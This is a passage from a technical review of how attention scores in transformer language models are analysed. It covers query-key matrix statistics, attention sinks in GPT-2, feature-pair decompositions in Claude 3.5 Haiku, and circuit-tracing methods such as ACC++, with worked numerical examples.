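They also compared the formula with Pythia-1.4B, a standard language model with published training checkpoints. They averaged the query-key products over the heads of each layer and multiplied in the model's representations of single tokens. Early in training, the formula strongly matched every layer except the first. The layers later drifted from the formula, starting with the earlier ones, and heads in the middle of the network specialised soonest. This comparison used covariance matrices, which are the same for $M$ and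 $-M$, so it can't show whether a head attends more or less to the predicted words.

The associations in $Q$ are fixed properties of the corpus, like the skip-trigrams of a one-layer model. The formula explains where attention starts, but in-context learning also needs scores that depend on which tokens have appeared together in the current prompt.

### Rotary models at offset zero

For the two rotary models in his survey, O'Desky reports only $M_0$, the matrix at offset zero. The count of negative eigenvalues is safe, because rotating the keys leaves the rows of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ independent for almost all weights. The symmetric share can change completely. Suppose again that $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are both the 2 × 2 identity and the rotation is 90 degrees per position. (The head dimension here equals $d$, so the eigenvalue theorem doesn't apply.)

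| Distance to the attended position | Symmetric share | Eigenvalues of the symmetric part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 and 1 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 and 0 |
| 2 | 100% | −1 and −1 |

Someone who measured only $M_0$ would conclude that this head attends to similar vectors. At a distance of two it avoids them.

In real heads, $M_0$ is still a good approximation for the pairs of coordinates that rotate slowly. For the fastest pair, usually only 54% of its contribution to $M_0$ remains at a distance of one token, and a different matrix is added with a weight of 84%. A fairer statistic would average over the distances at which a head attends, but computing it requires running the model on text. Saponati and colleagues also multiply the unrotated matrices, and their sample includes many rotary models, including the LLaMA and Mistral families. But rotation alone can't explain the near-zero symmetry scores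 in the table, because LLaMA2-7B is also rotary and scores 0.12.

### Scores that come from a bias

$M$ does not include the query bias, which changes a position's score by the same amount for every query. Both surveys include GPT-2, which has such biases, but neither accounts for this term.

The term is responsible for much of GPT-2's attention sink, the tendency of many heads to attend heavily to the first position regardless of content. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, measured how much attention the second half of a 40-token text paid to the first position, averaged over most of the deeper layers:

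| Change to the model | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Zero the key weights on three critical coordinates | 0.367 |
| Zero the key weights on three random coordinates | 0.563 |

The first multilayer perceptron gives the first position's vector very large values on a few coordinates. The key matrices map those coordinates to a direction that lines up with the query bias, so the first position gets a high attention score from every position. Swapping the processed position signal between positions 1 and 2 nearly removed the attention sink at position 1, while swapping the raw position vectors left it in place.

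Evenly spread attention would give the first position about 0.034 in this test, so a considerable sink remains without the query biases. $M$ may produce some of it. But two heads with identical $M$ can have different biases, so only one of them might have a strong sink even though every statistic of $M$ is the same for both.

Folding the bias into an enlarged $M$, as described earlier, still gives $d_h$ positive and $d_h$ negative eigenvalues, but the symmetric share moves towards one half because the bias adds equally to the symmetric and antisymmetric parts. This remedy works for GPT-2 but doesn't explain sinks in general. Ran-Milo and colleagues note that models without query biases also develop sinks, through other mechanisms.

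### Spectra and in-context algorithms

These statistics are a poor guide to in-context learning, as the induction heads of the earlier sections show. In the small example, the upper right block of $M$ is $5I$, where $I$ is the 3 × 3 identity, and all other entries are zero. Since $M^2 = 0$, the symmetric share is exactly one half. The symmetric part has three eigenvalues of 2.5 and three of −2.5, so they balance. The profile is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, 0)$, the same as for a typical random matrix, so these measures don't distinguish a perfect induction head from an untrained one. Replacing $5I$ with $-5I$ makes the head avoid matches but leaves the profile unchanged. The adjacency matrices that Nichani and colleagues found in the first layer also have this profile, because each position has at most one parent and every link points backwards.

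In a layer that takes a gradient step on regression examples, by contrast, $M$ is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues if training used a merged matrix, so its whole norm falls into the positive surplus. The same is true of the norm for a head that simply attends to similar tokens, whatever it copies from them. O'Desky says that the profiles are useful for classifying heads but don't identify what a head computes.

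Even the symmetric share can depend on parts of $M$ that don't affect the scores for the inputs the head receives. The three matrices in the earlier example with two equal input coordinates give identical scores, yet their symmetric shares are 100%, 50% and 10%. Weighting $M$ by the vectors that reach the head would remove this ambiguity. Testing whether the head contributes to in-context learning would still require running the model, for instance on repeated random tokens, and checking whether its predictions get worse when the head is removed.

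## Splitting attention scores in large models into pairs of features

To explain why a head attended to a particular word in a prompt, researchers expand a single attention score, $x_i^\top M x_j$, in terms of what the two residual-stream vectors contain. Statistics of the whole matrix can't explain individual cases like this. In the first layer of a small model, the vectors contain little more than the two tokens. Deep in a large model, they also contain information that earlier layers computed, for example that a word is a surname or that an answer is correct. To expand the score there, researchers first have to find directions that represent this information.

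The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each residual-stream vector from a few directions in a large dictionary. Analysts label each direction by reading the texts on which it is most active, and call the labeled direction a feature.

### A score as a table of feature pairs

The autoencoder writes each vector as

$$x_i = b + \sum_k a_{ik} f_k + e_i ,$$

where $b$ is a constant bias, $f_k$ is the direction of feature $k$, $a_{ik}$ is how active that feature is at position $i$, and $e_i$ is the error, the part that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Substituting this for both vectors gives

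$$x_i^\top M x_j = \sum_{k,l} a_{ik}\, a_{jl}\, f_k^\top M f_l + (\text{terms containing } b \text{ or } e).$$

The numbers $f_k^\top M f_l$ form an effective interaction matrix whose rows and columns correspond to features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes these numbers as potentials. They come from the weights alone, and even a large entry has no effect on a prompt where either feature is inactive.

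Consider a prompt that mentions Aunt Mary Sue and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary". Suppose a head attends from the second "Mary" to "Sue", and that two features are active at each position. With invented numbers and no bias, the table of terms might be:

| Query side | Key: "token after Mary" | Key: "name of aunt or uncle" | Key: error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 6.0 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 5.9 |
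| "Name of aunt or uncle" | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| Error | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The first cell is the product of two activations, 2 and 1.5, and a potential of 2. The nine cells add up to exactly 10.2, the head's score. The five cells that involve an error add up to only 0.5, partly because positive and negative values cancel, and their absolute values add up to 1.9.

Suppose the text also mentions an Aunt Jane. "Jane" has the same "name of aunt or uncle" feature as "Sue" but doesn't follow "Mary", so its score is 0.4 + 3.0, plus 0.2 from errors, or 3.6. The match between aunts' names, the second-largest cell in the table, adds 3.0 to both scores. It helps explain why both names score higher than ordinary words, but it doesn't favour "Sue" over "Jane", because the softmax depends only on differences between scores.

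### From a score to an answer

Anthropic's interpretability researchers applied this expansion to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their earlier method drew attribution graphs, which show how active features influence one another and the answer on a single prompt, but it treated the attention patterns as fixed. When a prompt contained "Aunt Sally" and ended with another "Aunt", the graph showed "Sally" features leading to the answer "Sally", but not why any head had attended to that name.

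Kamath and colleagues listed the feature-pair terms of each relevant head, ordered by size. They used a linear approximation of the normalisation layer, with its bias included in $b$, to keep the terms additive. The terms therefore only approximately predict the effect of removing a feature, because removing it would change the factor by which the layer rescales the vector. With rotary encoding, the matrix between the two features also depends on the offset between the query and key positions, so position affects the score without appearing as a feature.

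A model has too many heads to inspect every table, so they also calculated how much each head contributes to each link in the graph. If a source feature with direction $v_s$ influences a target feature with direction $v_t$ in the next layer, the contribution of head $h$, which they call its head loading, is

$$\alpha_s \alpha_t\, (v_t^\top C_h v_s)\, A^h_{ts} .$$

Here the $\alpha$s are activations, $C_h$ is the value-output path, and $A^h_{ts}$ is the attention from the target's position to the source's. A head has a high loading only if it attends to the source and carries information that affects the target.

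This calculation works only between neighbouring layers, because the number of routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. The researchers therefore trained an autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer. With this approach, links through the multilayer perceptrons are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. Two alternatives accumulated so much error across layers that error terms dominated the graphs. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents a related public tool for Qwen3-1.7B, for which a team at Fudan University added interpretable attention to the earlier kind of graph.

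### Case studies in Claude 3.5 Haiku

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads combined two rough rules, attending to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. An earlier group of heads had already copied "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", as previous-token heads do. The scores of these earlier heads came mainly from "first name" features on the query side and "title before a name" features on the key side, which are active on words such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". In the small models, previous-token heads did the same copying using positions alone. Kamath and colleagues left positional effects out of their analysis, so they don't know how much position contributed here.

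For the "Aunt Mary Sue" prompt, the attention scores included the two separate matches shown in the worked table. "Mary" interacted with "token after Mary", and the aunt-or-uncle features interacted with each other, while the cross terms were weak. In these heads, $M$ must therefore have rank at least 2 even for this one decision. The query-side bias also interacted with general name features, which raised the scores for names whatever the current token was.

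When the prompt asked in French for the opposite of "petit", a small set of heads turned "small" into "large". Query-side features for the idea of an opposite and key-side features for adjectives influenced where these heads attended.

The results were clearer for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The heads attended to the tokens of option B because a "correct answer" feature was active there. The query bias interacted with this feature, so the heads always favour correct answers, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Error terms obscured the inputs from other positions, so it remains unknown how the model worked out that 1945 was correct.

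In the last case, the model had to judge statements, such as whether a banana is yellow. Kamath and colleagues found that one set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another set did so when they clashed. They found no clear sign that the model recalled the banana's colour and compared it with the one in the question. The feature pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the first set's scores and lowered the second's, while "red" and "banana" did the reverse. The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, using a feature for numbers that go up in fives. The eigenvalues of $M$ tended to be positive in the first set and negative in the second, so here a statistic of the whole matrix agreed with the feature pairs.

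The researchers then changed features only where the selected heads compute their scores, and watched the model's answer:

| Prompt | Change to the scores | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Aunt Sally … Aunt" | Remove the aunt-or-uncle features from "Sally" | Common aunts' names replace "Sally" |
| Opposite of "petit" | Suppress "opposite" on the query side | "Petit" and French synonyms of it replace "grand" |
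| Multiple choice | Move "correct answer" from option B to A or C | The chosen option changes |
| "The color of a banana is yellow?" | Replace "yellow" with "red" on the query side | "Yes" becomes "No" |

These tests are much better evidence than the sorted lists, because a large term in a list may not affect the output. But the tests cover only a few prompts, and each label describes what a head does on one prompt. Kamath and colleagues expect the same heads to do other things on other prompts.

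### Letting training choose the pairs

Bilinear sparse dictionary learning, a method from 2024, trains its features to reconstruct the attention pattern. An ordinary autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the whole residual-stream vector, including parts that a given head doesn't use. The method uses one dictionary for queries and one for keys, and its developers tested it on three layers of GPT-2 small. Each dictionary had 2,400 features, of which 14 to 20 were active at a time. Pairing every query feature with every key feature in all 12 heads of a layer gives about 69 million potentials. A second round of training learned a mask that set potentials to zero if they weren't needed to reconstruct the attention pattern. The mask removed more than 99.9% of them, leaving between 25,000 and 51,000.

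GPT-2 kept almost all of its performance when run with the rebuilt attention patterns. This is a fairly lenient test, since damaging its attention patterns hurts performance less than damaging other parts. Between 80% and 95% of the features stopped being active during training. The developers thought attention might need surprisingly few features or the training might have been poor.

In one layer, a head known for promoting names from the context and a head known for suppressing repeated words had the same most active feature pair when they attended to names. This result supports the separation between $M$ and the value-output path.

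In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tried a stricter version of the idea, in which each feature is a single direction and each query feature interacts with just one key feature. They could closely reproduce a head's attention pattern only when the number of active features approached the head dimension, which defeats the purpose. In almost every version they trained, about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more features hardly helped. They suspect that single directions are too small a unit for attention, although they present the work as preliminary and also mention a possible problem with the training.

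### Comparing matching and mismatching keys

Lee and colleagues avoid dictionaries altogether. The analyst names a feature in advance and collects three kinds of vector: queries $q$, keys $k^+$ that match the query on that feature, and keys $k^-$ that don't, with everything else held the same. The method then computes

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^+)^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^-)^\top\big],$$

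a square matrix the size of the head dimension. Whatever the two kinds of key have in common cancels. A singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into paired directions ordered by strength, then gives the directions that carry the feature in the queries and in the keys. The number of pairs needed to capture 99% of the squared Frobenius norm estimates how many dimensions the feature occupies.

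They tested this on single heads trained to retrieve an item by two hidden variables. The method recovered the right number of dimensions for both variables as long as the head dimension exceeded their combined dimensions. When it didn't, the head represented the variables in overlapping directions and the estimates were wrong. To test causation, they swapped the parts of two keys that lay in the recovered directions, one key from the correct position and one from a randomly chosen position. Swapping the parts for both variables moved all the attention to the randomly chosen position, while swapping random directions moved much less of it.

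They then applied the method to two open language models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. They first studied heads that pick out items of a requested category, such as the fruits in a mixed list. In Llama, each of five categories took up one dimension. Swapping this five-dimensional part of the keys moved attention from one category to another, such as from a fruit to an animal, far more effectively than swapping five random dimensions. Some attention did not move, so these heads also use other information.

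The second analysis covered how models link things in a prompt. Each of 3,000 prompts described nine objects in nine labelled boxes and included a question about which box held one of them. A model can find the box by the object's place in the list (the jam came second) or by its identity (the box that went with the jam). Nine heads in Llama attended to the right box often enough to study. Place in the list usually took up two or three dimensions, and identity took up nine or ten. Neither number appeared to depend on how many objects there were, once there were enough. Exchanging only the place or identity part moved some of the attention, while exchanging both moved most of it.

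The same directions divide a score into a part due to order, a part due to identity and a remainder. In a published example, the remainder was visible for many tokens. The split also showed near-misses that the final attention weights would not show, including a wrong box that scored well on order. If the two sets of directions overlap, the shared part counts towards whichever set the analyst removes first. Lee and colleagues removed order first because it has fewer dimensions.

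The freedom in the factors affects this method because a change of basis $R$ turns $\Delta C$ into $R\, \Delta C\, R^{-1}$. The exact rank stays the same, but the singular vectors, the 99% estimate and how a score is split can all change. Rotary encoding restricts $R$ but does not remove this problem. The exchange experiments remain valid for the model as trained and are the more convincing part of the evidence, but they measured where attention went, not whether the model then named a different box.

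### Tracing signals along singular vectors

A third option is to take the directions from $M$ itself. Its singular value decomposition is

$$M = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x_i^\top M x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (u_k^\top x_i)(v_k^\top x_j) .$$

Each term compares one direction on the query side with one on the key side. Since $M$ doesn't depend on $R$, these directions don't either, apart from ties between singular values. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) used these directions to find which earlier parts of a model cause a head to attend to a given token. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduced an improved version of the method, ACC++.

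ACC++ expresses each residual-stream vector as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier heads and multilayer perceptrons. Pairing each of these components with each singular direction gives a list of candidate signals. A head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small has about 118 components and 64 directions, which give about 7,500 candidates on each side. Together, the candidates account for the whole attention score, with no error term.

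The method then scores each candidate by its effect on the attention weight, which builds in the competition between positions. Let $c_{mj}$ be what candidate $m$ adds to the score of position $j$, and let $p_j(t)$ be the attention weights after multiplying all the scores by $t$. The credit of candidate $m$ for the attention to position $s$ is

$$\int_0^1 p_s(t)\Big(c_{ms} - \sum_j p_j(t)\, c_{mj}\Big)\, dt .$$

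A candidate that raises every position's score equally gets no credit. If we apply this formula to the feature pairs in the two-aunt example and ignore all other positions, the match between aunts' names gets zero. The match between "Mary" and "token after Mary" gets 91% of the credit for raising the attention on "Sue" from an even 50% to 99.9%.

ACC++ next removes candidates in order of credit until the attention falls below a threshold, typically 2.5 times what evenly spread attention would give. It takes the removed candidates as the explanation for the attention, then repeats the procedure for the heads they came from. This traces a circuit from a single run of the model. The main test task was indirect object identification, in which a model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" and should continue with "Mary".

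| Model | Nodes per circuit, 2025 method | Nodes, ACC++ | Links, 2025 method | Links, ACC++ | Interpretable signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

Most signals used a single singular direction. The smaller circuits agreed with published reference circuits about as well as the larger ones had, which suggests that the older method included much that was unnecessary. A small circuit may not be the only one, because greedily removing candidates finds just one set whose loss would end the attention. The size of that set also depends on the threshold.

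For the last column, a language model wrote a short description of each signal. A description passed if a judge model accepted it more often for texts that strongly activate the signal than for random texts. This test is easy to pass, and Franco and colleagues say it separates signal from noise without measuring how good a description is. The share of signals whose descriptions passed was lowest in the largest model, which is discouraging for work on bigger models, but three models from different families can't establish a trend.

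Removing or strengthening the signals substantially changed performance on the naming task, while doing the same to random signals had much weaker effects. These interventions were tiny compared with the residual stream and barely changed its direction (the cosine similarity was close to 0.99), so it is unlikely that the model failed simply because they had damaged it.

### How much depends on the directions

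The score is one number, and each method divides it differently. A second autoencoder with a larger dictionary might split "name of aunt or uncle" into several narrower features and spread its 3.0 over several cells. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that their small heads had broken each hidden variable, which the experimenters had thought of as one feature, into independent parts. They conclude that a human definition of a feature may not match the unit the model uses, and their method can find only what the analyst thought to look for.

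Singular vectors need no such decision, but they are always at right angles to one another, which features need not be. Also, if $M$ compares two features with equal strength, any rotated pair of directions describes it equally well, so the decomposition might return two mixtures of "Mary" and "aunt's name" instead of the two features. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) reports that the directions often line up with features in practice. The rates of interpretable signals give this some support, more for GPT-2 than for Gemma.

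Sorting terms by size can also hide the combined effect of many small ones. With 100 active features at each position, a score has 10,000 feature-pair terms. If each contributes 0.001, together they add 10 to the score, though no single term stands out. Kamath and colleagues call their own account of two matches a dramatic oversimplification, since several other kinds of interaction also contributed. The learned mask addresses this problem most directly, because it removes small terms and then checks that the attention pattern remains, but it has been tried only on a small model.

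Unexplained remainders are harder to remove. Autoencoders leave an error, and contrastive covariances leave unexplained whatever the analyst didn't name. ACC++ leaves no remainder in the score, but when a signal comes from a multilayer perceptron, it doesn't trace what caused the perceptron to produce that signal.

### Heads that share the work

All these tables describe one head at a time, but a single attentional function may not be confined to one head. Jermyn and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer transformer, using features that can draw on any weighted combination of a layer's heads. With each feature limited to one head, two to four times as many had to be active for the same accuracy. These single-head features also more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. In a separate test, one dictionary trained on two layers together needed about half as many active features as two dictionaries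 trained on one layer each. Both results suggest that models spread a single attentional function over several heads and layers.

Kamath and colleagues saw the same effect in their interventions, where they had to alter 3% to 10% of the heads to change an answer. They attribute this to later heads starting to attend when an earlier one stops. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many alterations. So if an experiment on one head leaves the answer unchanged, that is weak evidence that the head's feature pairs don't matter.

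A head can also attend strongly without affecting the output, and explaining why such a head attends where it does would reveal little about the model's answer. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) measured how strongly each of 448 heads in one model attended from special marker tokens to the names that belonged to them. It compared this with how much a name-based measure of the model's behaviour fell when the head's average output replaced its actual one, and found a rank correlation of 0.01. Head loadings reduce the risk of studying a head that doesn't affect the answer by selecting heads according to what they carry, and interventions that change the answer reduce it further.

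### What the feature pairs show about in-context behaviour

In the small attention-only models, an induction head matched identical tokens, which showed up as a strong diagonal in a token-by-token matrix. In large models, the same arrangement of heads matches much more than tokens. The heads in the "Aunt Sally" case relied so heavily on the kind of person a name refers to that removing this one feature ended the copying. Luger and colleagues describe a head that does induction on rhyme. At the end of a line of verse, it attends from "gleam" back to the line break after "dream", and the feature pairs that contribute to its score involve the "-ea" sound at the end of a line. Jermyn and colleagues found induction features for surnames, for syllables that begin with C or K, and for words about directions. A diagonal over tokens would miss most of these matches because the matching tokens differ.

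In the boxes experiment, Llama uses a link between the jam and box Z that it could not have learned in training, because the link exists only in the prompt. Its heads must therefore compare labels that earlier layers attached to the objects and boxes while processing the prompt. Order and identity occupy different directions, so a head can track both, and the exchange experiments suggest that it does.

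ACC++ also finds that the same head can reach the same answer from different information. In GPT-2 small, circuits for the naming task fell into two groups, depending on which of the two names came first. One well-known head copies the right name in both. When that name comes second, four earlier heads mark it with a signal that the automatic description labels as the second item in a parallel pair, and the copying head responds to a matching signal at the final word. That cue doesn't help when the name comes first, and the head relies on more general signals about parallel structure. Knowing only which heads were involved would not be enough to tell these two mechanisms apart. In Pythia-160M, the circuits differed more with the surface wording.

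The multilingual model mGPT gave a similar result on a version of the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. Its circuits grouped first by sentence structure and then by language, so some signals are common to all four languages and others are specific to one. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, with a correlation of 0.88 between circuit distance and family distance, but this rests on only six language pairs.

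In nearly all of these cases, the model has to find the right item in the prompt. Working out a rule from labelled examples, as the regression models did, is a different problem, and little research has examined the attention scores that large models use for it. Kamath and colleagues list in-context learning, entity binding and state tracking as subjects for future work.
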